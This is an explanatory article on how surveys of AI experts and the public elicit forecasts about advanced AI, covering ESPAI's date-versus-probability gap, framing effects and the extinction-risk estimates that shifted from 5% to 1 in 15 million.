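# How surveys measure beliefs about unprecedented technological change

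## What do surveys about the future of AI measure?

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of their field since at least 2009. They ask when machines will be able to do the work that people do, what this will mean for jobs and economic growth, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list nine such surveys from before 2020 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and larger ones have followed. People usually cite the results as a single figure, such as a year for human-level AI or a percentage for human extinction.

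A survey result about the future of AI summarizes the answers a group of people gave on a particular day. It is harder to tell whether those answers reflect what they believe, because nobody can yet check most of the predictions and many respondents had thought little about the subject before they were asked.

### The main surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022, 738 people answered. In October 2023, 2,778 did, about one in six of those invited. The 2023 respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run.

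ESPAI's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the state in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A researcher who expects such machines in 2040, but expects employers to wait until 2070 to buy them, should answer 2040. Respondents must also assume that science continues without a major disruption, even if they expect a world war.

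The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute organised it to have subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) predict global risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and try to change one another's minds. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

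The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public every month, and plans to do so for three years. The questions cover AI's progress and its effects on areas such as work, science and energy use. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers track how their views change.

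The fourth project, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast American economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first based on their own view of where AI is heading and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. The Forecasting Research Institute was also involved in this study, so when it uses the same technique as the XPT and LEAP, that reflects one group's preference and doesn't independently confirm that the technique works.

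Public opinion polls are a separate tradition, in which one or two thousand adults answer short, mostly multiple-choice questions about how worried they are or what they would like the government to do. The traditions overlap, since LEAP and the economists' study include members of the public and ESPAI includes questions about concern.

### Beliefs as numbers

A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that expresses how strongly a person expects an event. Two people can look at the same sky and give rain a 30% and a 60% chance without either miscalculating. *Elicitation* is the procedure a researcher uses to get someone to state such a number.

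Experimental economists can give a stated probability a concrete meaning by using a list of choices, which Healy describes in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*. In every row, option A pays $10 if the event happens, and option B pays $10 with a fixed chance that rises from 0% at the top of the list to 100% at the bottom. A sensible person chooses A at the top and B at the bottom, and the row where they switch gives their probability for the event. Someone who switches at 30% considers a bet on the event as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of winning. Most surveys just ask for a percentage, which is supposed to mean the same thing. But the bet only works if somebody eventually sees whether the event happened and pays out. That is a serious obstacle for a question about the year 2100, and the bet cannot work for human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened.

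Surveys ask for numerical probabilities, even though words such as "likely" come more naturally, because people attach different probabilities to the same words. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, gives the example of a long-running American survey in which people rate their chance of losing their job as very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely. Two people who choose the same answer may hold different beliefs. One person's usage also shifts with the subject. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017), in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, point out that a "likely" snowfall in December may imply a higher probability than a "likely" snowfall in October. Researchers can also compare percentages with what later happens, which they cannot do with phrases.

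People's estimates of the probability of familiar events are fairly accurate when researchers compare them with statistics or actual outcomes. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff describe a large American study in which older adults estimated their chance of living to 75 or 85. The average estimates were close to those in life tables, and the individual estimates helped to predict who would still be alive at those ages. American teenagers surveyed in 1997 were about right, on average, about their chance of finishing high school by age 20.

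The same teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at 18% on average, when the true figure was under 0.1%. Interviews suggested that this was partly because some young people said "fifty-fifty" when they meant that they had no idea. A survey records that answer as 50%, which looks like an estimate even though the respondent didn't have one.

### Forecasts and attitudes

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. Concern, support and approval are attitudes, which express how a person feels about something or what they want done. Headlines often confuse the two, and some survey questions make them hard to distinguish. ESPAI's respondents rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues note that a high rating could mean the respondent thinks the scenario especially disastrous, especially likely,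 or both, and that they cannot tell which from their data. For example, someone might be alarmed by an AI-designed virus they give a 1% chance, or by a flood of fake videos they are certain will come.

The economists' study separates forecasts from preferences more cleanly. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast how each of six policies, including universal basic income, would affect economic growth and the share of people in the workforce. They asked separately whether respondents favoured the policy. Someone who expects a basic income to shrink the workforce but wants it anyway can report both views. But Manski raises the possibility that people confuse what they expect with what they want, so even when the questions are separate, forecasts might partly reflect hopes and fears.

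### What the lack of precedent takes away

A sixty-year-old estimating the chance of reaching 85 can draw on the lives of parents and neighbours, a doctor's remarks, and the recorded deaths of millions of people. Machines that can do all human work have never existed, so survey respondents have no past frequency to recall when asked about them, and researchers have none to compare the answers with.

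Forecasters still have some methods to use. Grace and colleagues mention extending past trends in AI, looking at classes of similar events, and applying economic models. But forecasters have to decide which trend to extend and which events are similar, and well-informed people decide differently. They may disagree, for example, about whether human-level AI resembles electricity, the industrial revolution, or nothing before it. A person's probability may depend largely on that judgment, which no data set settles.

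Forecasters of advanced AI also lack feedback. Manski discusses an old comparison in economics between people who form expectations and an expert pool player, who predicts where the ball will go without knowing any physics. He argues that the player can do this because the table stays the same and there are endless chances to practise. AI forecasters have neither advantage. Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes, all short-term, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* appeared roughly three years after the tournament. Nobody can yet tell whether the people who gave 10% to some event in 2100 were *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that experts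 know AI systems well, but none has a track record of predicting human-level AI in particular.

How far ahead people forecast may affect their effort as well as their skill. Drawing on the XPT, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look harder for evidence on their own side when they are less likely to face an embarrassing correction. The paper bases this interpretation on a pattern in the forecasts and did not test it by experiment.

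Only 7.6% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most of these AI researchers probably came up with their dates while taking the survey. Grace and colleagues find the low figure reassuring, since it suggests that people with an ideological stake in the subject did not dominate the sample.

### Stored beliefs and constructed ones

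A survey answer can be seen as a more or less accurate report of a belief the person already holds, or as something the person puts together during the interview from whatever comes to mind. According to *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a book chapter on measuring people's values, elicitation is a neutral tool when people have well-defined opinions, but when they do not know what they want, the procedure can become a major force in shaping what they appear to want.

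The best-known argument that people construct their survey answers when asked comes from political science, in Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). When interviewers asked the same people the same political question six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Some earlier scholars had explained this by arguing that many citizens have no real opinion and pick almost at random, and others by arguing that citizens have stable opinions which vague questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman proposed instead that most people hold conflicting "considerations", or reasons for leaning one way or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially any that the questionnaire or the news has just made prominent, and people base their answers on those.

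The order of survey questions can change people's answers. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States when asked directly. The figure rose to 73% in a different random half of the sample, who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. Recent experiences could similarly affect answers about AI, so a researcher who has just read about an AI's mathematical proof might give a very different date for the same milestone than one who has just watched a robot drop a plate.

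A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by asking about the same thing in a different way. To detect one, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should then hold the same beliefs on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version. Framing effects are hard to explain if answers report stored beliefs, because careless reporting would cause errors in both directions that largely cancel in a big sample, while framing effects shift a whole group's answers in one direction.

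Different answers to two versions of a question don't always mean that people's beliefs are unstable, because versions that look equivalent to a researcher can mean different things to the people answering. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff interviewed people about expected changes in "prices in general", a phrase that economists had taken to mean inflation. Many interviewees thought of petrol or food, but they were more likely to think of the whole economy when asked about "inflation". Their answers to the two questions could therefore differ even if their beliefs were stable.

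People can also hold a firm belief without attaching a number to it. Someone may be quite sure that AI will not wipe out humanity but have no view on whether the chance is 1% or one in a million. In that case, the person constructs only the number while answering the survey. This may partly explain the largest framing effect in the field, in which members of the public typically put the risk at 5% in one format and at 1 in 15 million in another.

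How much the method of asking affects experts' answers is in dispute. In a comment under the XPT announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that it mattered less because most of the tournament's experts already had considered views. That is plausible for people who study catastrophic risks for a living, but it describes ESPAI's much larger sample poorly, since few of those respondents had thought hard about the timing of advanced AI. Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that such effects occur in sophisticated respondents as well as naive ones, though their evidence concerns political opinions, not probabilities. The sensible default is to assume that most answers about advanced AI are at least partly constructed when the question is asked, and more so the less a person has thought about the subject beforehand.

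### From several answers to one figure

Suppose three people give the chance that a machine will be able to do any office job by certain years.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Carla | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| Median | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Mean | 9% | 30% | 50% |

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, which in this table is always Ben's. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and Anna's high figures raise it. Any row of the table, plotted as a line across the years, is a *cumulative probability curve*. It shows the chance that the event has happened by each date, so it can rise or stay level but never fall.

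ESPAI's headline dates come from curves like these. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then take the mean of all the curves. Applied to the table, this method gives "a 50% chance by 2050", although none of the three people said 50% for 2050. Ben, the middle respondent, would not reach 50% until some time after 2050.

The word "median" can also describe a single person's forecast, which causes confusion. Someone's median forecast of economic growth in 2050, for example, is the value they think the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Karger and colleagues collected this value from each respondent, along with a low and a high value for some questions, and then took the median across respondents, so their headline numbers are medians of medians.

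The published figure depends on four choices as well as on what Anna, Ben and Carla think. The first is how to word the question, including what counts as an office job. The second is the response scale, which might be a percentage, "1 in X", a set of phrases or a box marked "agree". The third is whom to invite, and not everyone accepts. The economists who answered Karger and colleagues were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to compensate. The fourth is how to average, which in the table moves the figure for 2050 from 40% to 50% for the same answers.

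## Does it matter whether people are asked for a date or for a probability?

In the table above, Ben gives a 20% chance that a machine will be able to do any office job by 2040. A researcher could get this answer by naming the year and asking for the probability, or by naming the probability and asking for the year. Both questions should lead to the same point on Ben's curve, but real respondents' answers often depend on which question they are asked. In the 2023 ESPAI, people asked for dates put HLMI about half as far away as people asked for probabilities did.

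### How ESPAI asks

AI Impacts randomly splits its respondents into two halves. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, one half saw "How likely is it that HLMI exists" above three boxes, for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and typed a percentage into each. The other half saw "How many years until you expect" above boxes for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability, and typed a number of years into each. Researchers name each format after the numbers they supply rather than the numbers they collect, so the first is a *fixed-years question* and the second is a *fixed-probabilities question*.

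Both halves read the same definition of HLMI, and each person kept the same format for the questions about particular tasks and occupations. Grace and colleagues did this to avoid confusing people. It has a cost, though: no respondent answered in both formats, so nobody knows how many would have contradicted themselves, or which answer they would have kept if someone had pointed it out. (The 40 years, incidentally, is a mistake. The other fixed-years questions use 10, 20 and 50. A typo changed the last figure for HLMI in 2016, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the surveys stay comparable.)

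*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 survey, calls the two formats logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on a person's probability curve. Someone who answers "20 years" when asked when the probability will reach 50% should answer "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years.

### The size of the gap

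In both 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years sooner when people were asked for dates than when they were asked for probabilities. In 2023 it took 17 years (2040) for people asked for dates and 34 years (2057) for people asked for probabilities. Grace (2022) reported 29 and 46 years from the same two questions.

These figures come from the averaged curves, and averaging could create or exaggerate a gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also finds the gap in the raw 2023 answers. The median answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) mostly show a gap in the same direction. The table compares the two formats, with all times in years from the survey.

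| Milestone | Median answers of people asked for dates | Median answers of people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | 10% in 5, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| HLMI, 2016 | 10% in 15, 50% in 40, 90% in 100 | 1% in 10, 10% in 20, 30% in 40 |
| All occupations, 2023 | 10% in 40, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |
| Surgeon, 2016 | 10% in 10, 50% in 30, 90% in 50 | 5% in 10, 20% in 20, 50% in 50 |
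| Retail salesperson, 2016 | 10% in 5, 50% in 13.5, 90% in 20 | 30% in 10, 60% in 20, 91.5% in 50 |
| Truck driver, 2016 | 10% in 5, 50% in 10, 90% in 20 | 50% in 10, 75% in 20, 95% in 50 |

In 2023, the typical person asked for dates expected an even chance of HLMI within 20 years. The typical person asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The times to a 10% chance also differed by a factor of two, at 5 years for people asked for dates and 10 years for people asked for probabilities. The ratio is exactly two in both cases partly by luck, since nearly everyone answers in round numbers.

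AI Impacts slightly overstates the 2016 results when it says that fixed-years questions, which ask for a probability, universally produced later forecasts. For truck drivers, the date group and the probability group both gave an even chance at 10 years. At 20 years, the date group gave 90% and the probability group gave 75%. For surgeons at 50 years, the date group gave 90% and the probability group gave 50%.

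Retail sales is a useful case because most respondents expected it to be automated fairly soon, so the years in the question cover the period they had in mind. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski plots, people asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for 2043. Among people asked for dates, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance, so an answer that was typical in the first group was unusually cautious in the second. The first group's median for 2073 was 90%, but about 85% of the second group named a year well before then for a 90% chance.

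Other samples show the gap as well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked 289 AI researchers about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The people asked for dates again gave shorter timelines. The paper gives the difference as 57%, but the coefficient it reports (−0.570, on a logarithmic scale) works out at about 43% shorter. The same calculation for the 2016 survey gives about 29%. Neither result is strong by itself. The 2016 one only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Zhang and colleagues warn that theirs would not be significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested. But the direction is the same in all four surveys. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an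 online marketplace for small paid jobs, showed the gap too when they tried out the 2016 questions, so it isn't limited to people who work on AI.

Respondents who got identical questions differed far more than the two formats differ on average. Among people asked in 2023 when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the 15th-percentile answer was 7 years and the 85th was 50. But individual differences tend to average out, while the format shifts the average itself.

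### A survey where the midpoints agreed

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, randomised the same two formats in a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, meaning one that perceives or feels things from its own point of view. The fixed years were 2024, 2034 and 2100.

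After fitting a curve to each person's answers, the survey found no significant difference in median forecasts between the formats (p = .882, well above the usual .05 cutoff). That counts against assuming that the gap in ESPAI would appear in every survey. The raw answers differed more, though. Researchers asked for dates gave 2100 as the year by which the probability would reach 90%, but those asked for the probability by 2100 gave 70%. The mismatch was larger among the public, who gave 90% by 2075 when asked for dates and 60% by 2100 when asked for probabilities. For earlier years, the probability format gave the higher figures. Researchers asked for dates put 10% at 2030 and 50% at 2050, so a straight line between those points gives 18% for 2034, while researchers asked directly about 2034 said 25%. Answers given as probabilities were more spread out over the century, which a comparison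 of medians can miss. The survey also differed from ESPAI in its subject, its choice of years and its way of fitting curves, and any of these might explain why the medians were so close.

Nobody will be able to score these forecasts soon. Respondents gave only about a 60% chance that people could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience if somebody built one.

### An experiment with answers that can be checked

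The best evidence on the formats themselves comes from questions unrelated to advanced AI. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a Forecasting Research Institute study presented in 2024, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast ordinary quantities, such as the dollar's closing value against the Russian rouble on 31 May 2024. In the *probability format*, respondents divided 100 percentage points among ranges of values (below 80 roubles, 80 to 85, and so on up to 95 or more). In the *quantile format*, they saw five percentages, from 5% to 95%, and gave a value for each. For 5%, for example, they gave the value they thought the rate had a 5% chance of being at or below. The probability format resembles ESPAI's fixed-years question because the researcher supplies the values, and the quantile format resembles its fixed-probabilities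 question.

The study had thirty questions in five sets of six. Everyone answered the same two sets in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped, and the other three sets in the surveys between. Because the outcomes became known, the researchers could score every forecast, which no one can do for HLMI forecasts.

Quantile forecasts measured skill much more consistently than probability forecasts did. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was .58 for quantile forecasts and .26 for probability forecasts. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy across the first and fifth surveys for quantile forecasts, compared with 17% for probability forecasts. Zhu and colleagues recommend the quantile format, especially for identifying good forecasters.

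The study scored each format by its own rule, so its scores can't show whether asking for dates gives truer answers about AI. The scoring probably also accounts for some of the difference in steadiness. In the team's simulations, when the outcome was what people expected, the scores for probability forecasts bunched together and barely reflected skill. When the outcome was surprising, a poor forecaster who had put a high probability on an extreme range could get a perfect score by luck. A format can also rank people reliably while pushing all of their answers too high or too low, and that kind of error matters for a date.

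The quantile format also confused people. Some gave values that fell as the percentages rose, and others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, apparently because they misunderstood what to enter. ESPAI has had similar trouble. In 2023, 196 respondents gave probabilities that decreased over time, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities, and a few of them had evidently spread 100% across the three dates. Others entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed the impossible answers and converted the years.

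### Why would the format change the answer?

ESPAI's random split shows that the format causes the gap, but not how. None of these studies was designed to test an explanation, and Zhang and colleagues left the question for future work. Still, the results above fit some explanations better than others.

*Anchoring* happens when a number people have already seen pulls their answer towards it. Respondents who read 10, 20 and 40 years may take this as a hint about when sensible people expect HLMI. Those with no firm view might then spread their probability over that range, which would imply a later date than they would have given unprompted. This explanation fits the answers about retail sales reasonably well, because people asked for dates expected the change sooner than most of the years listed. It doesn't fit the answers about automating all occupations. People asked for dates put an even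 chance 70 years away, so a list that ended at 50 should have pulled the other group's expectations earlier. Instead, that group gave only a 10% chance by 50 years, while the date group put a 10% chance at 40 years. Zhang and colleagues offered 10, 20 and 50 years and also found a gap, but they changed the definition of the milestone too. A clean test would randomly assign one group to see 10, 20 and 40 years and another to see 20, 50 and 100.

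Reluctance to give extreme probabilities may explain part of the difference. A respondent who avoids anything near 0% or 100% will give early dates too much probability and late dates too little. This produces a flatter curve, which is how AI Impacts describes the fixed-years answers from 2016, and matches the spread-out forecasts of subjective experience. It would also explain why people asked about truck drivers were so slow to get from 75% to 95%. But in 2023 the fixed-years group gave later forecasts for HLMI even at the low end, where avoiding tiny numbers would have made them earlier. Respondents also didn't especially avoid extremes. The median answer for automating all occupations within 10 years was 0%, and more than a quarter gave retail sales a 100% chance by 2073.

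Rounding is a weaker candidate explanation. People count years in fives, tens and fifties, so someone whose best estimate is 35 years may write 20 or 50. This may well add noise, but it could halve a timeline only if the rounding were heavily skewed downward, and there is no obvious reason why people should round down more often than up.

The two questions may bring different things to mind, which is the explanation that best fits the idea that people construct their answers on the spot. "How many years until" implies that the event will happen, so the respondent thinks about the route to it: current systems, recent progress, the steps remaining. "How likely is it" by a certain year leaves open the possibility that it won't happen, and may prompt thoughts of obstacles, dead ends and earlier predictions that failed. Researchers could check this easily by comparing what the two halves of the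 sample wrote in the ESPAI questionnaire's optional box for listing important considerations, which comes right after the HLMI question.

A related problem is how respondents can say "never". Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist can answer a fixed-years question by giving no probability above 70%. But if asked for the date by which the chance reaches 90%, they have no true answer to give. Dreksler and colleagues did not let respondents choose "never" when asked for dates, and suspect that this made the dates too early and less reliable. When they asked separately for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, the average answer was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public. ESPAI's form accepts "never" as a typed answer, which Grace and colleagues convert to 100 million years. Few people seem to use it. The average answer for the 90% date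 of HLMI is about 457,000 years, and about one "never" in every 200 answers would be enough to produce that. Many respondents who seriously doubt that HLMI will ever arrive may have typed a large round number instead, though the median answer of 50 years suggests that it wasn't very large. This cannot explain the gap at 10%, however, because even a strong doubter could answer that question honestly.

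Some respondents may also have no single probability curve. A person might think that the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving is anywhere from 20 to 40 years away. If asked for that date, they might give the earliest one that seems defensible, 20 years. If asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, they might choose a number in the middle of the range that seems defensible, such as 30%. Both answers fit their belief, which is vaguer than either question allows. A survey could test this by asking people for a range in each format and checking whether the ranges overlap.

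### Living with two answers

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Their widely quoted year of 2047 for a 50% chance of HLMI therefore combines one group's forecast of 2040 with another's of 2057. Equal weighting is reasonable, and it would work well if one format gave dates that were too early and the other gave dates that were too late. If both err in the same direction, the combined forecast is less accurate than the better of the two.

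Adamczewski considers the more radical objection that answers so sensitive to framing show experts have no well-defined, stable opinion to combine. He accepts that the separate results should be available, but thinks researchers must combine them to produce anything useful. He is right about headline figures, provided that readers can also see the 17-year gap between the separate results, 2040 and 2057. Anyone using the combined date of 2047 in a plan should at least check whether the plan still makes sense with those two dates.

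The question format affects the forecast dates more than it affects changes over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2051 to 2040 among people asked for dates, and from 2068 to 2057 among people asked for probabilities. Both dates moved 11 years earlier, so either format shows that researchers' expectations moved sharply. But comparing a survey that asked for dates with one that asked for probabilities could show a large shift in opinion where there was none.

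ESPAI could eventually help settle which format does better, because it used both for dozens of narrower tasks, some of which have since become possible. Levermore (2023) scored the near-term forecasts from 2016 against events, and the same could be done for each format separately. He cautions that accuracy on nearby milestones may be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones. Asking for dates also tends to produce earlier forecasts, so that format will look better whenever AI moves faster than researchers expected and worse whenever it moves more slowly, whether or not it helps people think more clearly. A fair comparison would need many questions on which the experts' forecasts were too early and many on which they were too late.

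## How can a survey capture a belief that something is very unlikely?

Asking for a date instead of a probability roughly halves the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence. Answers about human extinction can shift much more. In the largest shift researchers have found, the same group of people first put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 in 20 and later at 1 in 15 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey of 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers look sensible, since they fall between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%).

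In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including the chance of a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), of a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

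The new answer for extinction, 1 in 15 million, is 750,000 times smaller than the old answer of 5%. With about eight billion people alive, the old answer amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the new one to about 530. A government that weighed the cost of a precaution against the deaths it might prevent could easily accept it based on the old figure and reject it based on the new one.

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports similar percentage answers from a separate survey of 395 people aged 19 to 79, who gave median chances of extinction of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The 100-year figure matches the XPT's. The three figures are also roughly consistent with one another, because a steady 5% risk per century would add up to about 23% over five centuries. However, everyone answered all three questions, so people may have adjusted one answer to suit another.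 Percentage answers can therefore be repeatable and consistent and still differ by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the answers similar people give on another form.

### Two changes at once

The later form replaced percentages with "1 in X" and showed people a list of examples, some with very low probabilities. Separating the effects of the two changes would take four versions of the question, but the institute used only two.

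| Median for extinction by 2100 | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tried |
| "1 in X" | not tried | 1 in 15 million |

The order could matter as well. Everybody gave percentages first, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change had lowered the answers. One said that people see odds mainly for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages mainly for events that could go either way, such as elections. If so, the "1 in X" format would lower the answers even without the examples. Another reader suspected that the list of examples was responsible, because it contained so many unlikely events. A commenter then proposed a test that would fill the two empty cells of the table. One group would see the chance of dying from lightning as a percentage,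 and the other would see odds for common things only, such as rolling a five or finding a shared birthday in a room of ten people.

The institute has since varied the examples, though not the scale. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the result to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers cut the least likely examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger was not sure whether these people had no idea how to judge so small a chance or used the lowest number to show that they thought the risk was very low.

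Answers also depend on the numeric scale. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated how likely various hazards were on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates. Showing some participants a set of comparison risks or a *risk ladder*, which lists known risks in order of likelihood, did not weaken this effect.

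A person with no clear figure in mind might write 10 in the box, which means 10% on the "1 in x" form but 0.01% on the "x in 100,000" form. The "1 in x" form doesn't produce small probabilities by itself, because people have to write large numbers to get them. In the XPT survey, the list probably showed respondents that numbers in the millions were acceptable, and "1 in x" gave them an easy way to write one. If so, neither change alone would have produced the whole drop, but confirming this would require testing each change separately.

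### Why a tiny belief can become a large percentage

Most people answer percentage questions in whole numbers. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 100,000 chance must choose between 0%, which suggests the event is impossible, and 1%, which is a thousand times too high. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, which reports a poll about a warning on AI from the Center for AI Safety, found that the most common answer for the likelihood of extinction was about 1%. It estimated that 13% of the population would choose exactly zero. Some people who answered 1% may have meant one in a hundred and others one in a billion, but their answers look the same in the data.

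Rounding cannot explain everything, though. It would turn tiny beliefs into 1%, not into the XPT survey's 2% and 5%.

A percentage scale also stops at zero, so answers near the bottom have much more room to be too high than too low. If a person believes the chance is 0.1%, a careless answer can be too low by at most a tenth of a percentage point but too high by almost a hundred points. Even if people were equally likely to err in either direction, the average answer would be too high. The American teenagers who greatly overestimated their chance of dying within a year had almost no room to underestimate it.

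Some of those teenagers said "fifty-fifty" when they meant that they had no idea. A few such answers can greatly raise an average. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 answer 0.1% and the other 10, who have no view, answer 50%. The mean is (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 50) ÷ 100, or 5.09%. Journalists would report a 5% risk, although nobody gave an answer near 5% and almost all of the figure comes from people with no opinion. The median is 0.1%, the answer that most people gave.

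Using the median limits this problem only if such answers are few. If 30 people out of 100 write 50% because they have no idea, the median falls about 71% of the way up the other 70 answers instead of in the middle. The XPT survey's figures are medians, so a few such answers cannot have produced them, though a large number might have raised them somewhat. Researchers can check by asking anyone who answers 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or are unsure.

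Changing the answer box can also reduce these answers. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly gave Dutch adults one of three ways to state the chance of events such as dying or catching flu. Some typed a number, some clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, and some clicked on the same line and then saw part of it magnified. People who used either line gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than people who typed, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. But a line helps little with the risks in the XPT survey. On a 15-centimetre line, a 1 in 15 million chance is a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre from the end, so even a strong magnifier would not separate it from zero.

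People may also overestimate the chance of rare events before they answer a survey question. Preston and Baratta reported in 1948 that participants in a betting game treated low probabilities as higher than they were and high ones as lower. The pattern appeared among both students and university teachers of mathematics, statistics and psychology, who presumably knew probability theory well. This suggests that training does not remove the tendency, although bets are not the same as stated probabilities, since a person may pay too much for a lottery ticket while knowing the odds exactly.

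Other respondents choose a number for how it sounds. Karger gave Rodriguez the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist about this, and that the chance was not zero but "maybe like 15%". Another optimist might have said one in a million and meant much the same. Someone who wants to convey "small, but not nothing" has to find a number that feels that way, and the feeling depends on the scale. One commenter on the XPT thought that 0.1% feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal. Researchers who study how patients understand medical risks have found a similar "1-in-X effect", in which people tend to judge a risk as larger when they read it as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". A respondent who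 wants to sound unworried on a "1 in X" form would therefore need a very large X.

Stating a very small probability is harder for people who struggle with numbers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* excluded participants who gave a percentage above 100. A respondent who makes that mistake is unlikely to notice that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same.

### Would experts move as far?

The institute gave its second form only to the public. Most quoted figures about AI and extinction come from experts, so it matters a great deal whether that form would have changed their answers too.

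The institute's employee who argued that most of the tournament's experts already had considered views made a different case for superforecasters, who work with probabilities constantly and so should be less affected by a switch from percentages to odds. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that both groups would probably move less than the public, but replied that a shift much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If superforecasters moved by three orders of magnitude and experts by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. Both figures would be far too small to attract the attention that the originals did, and the well-known gap between the two groups would disappear.

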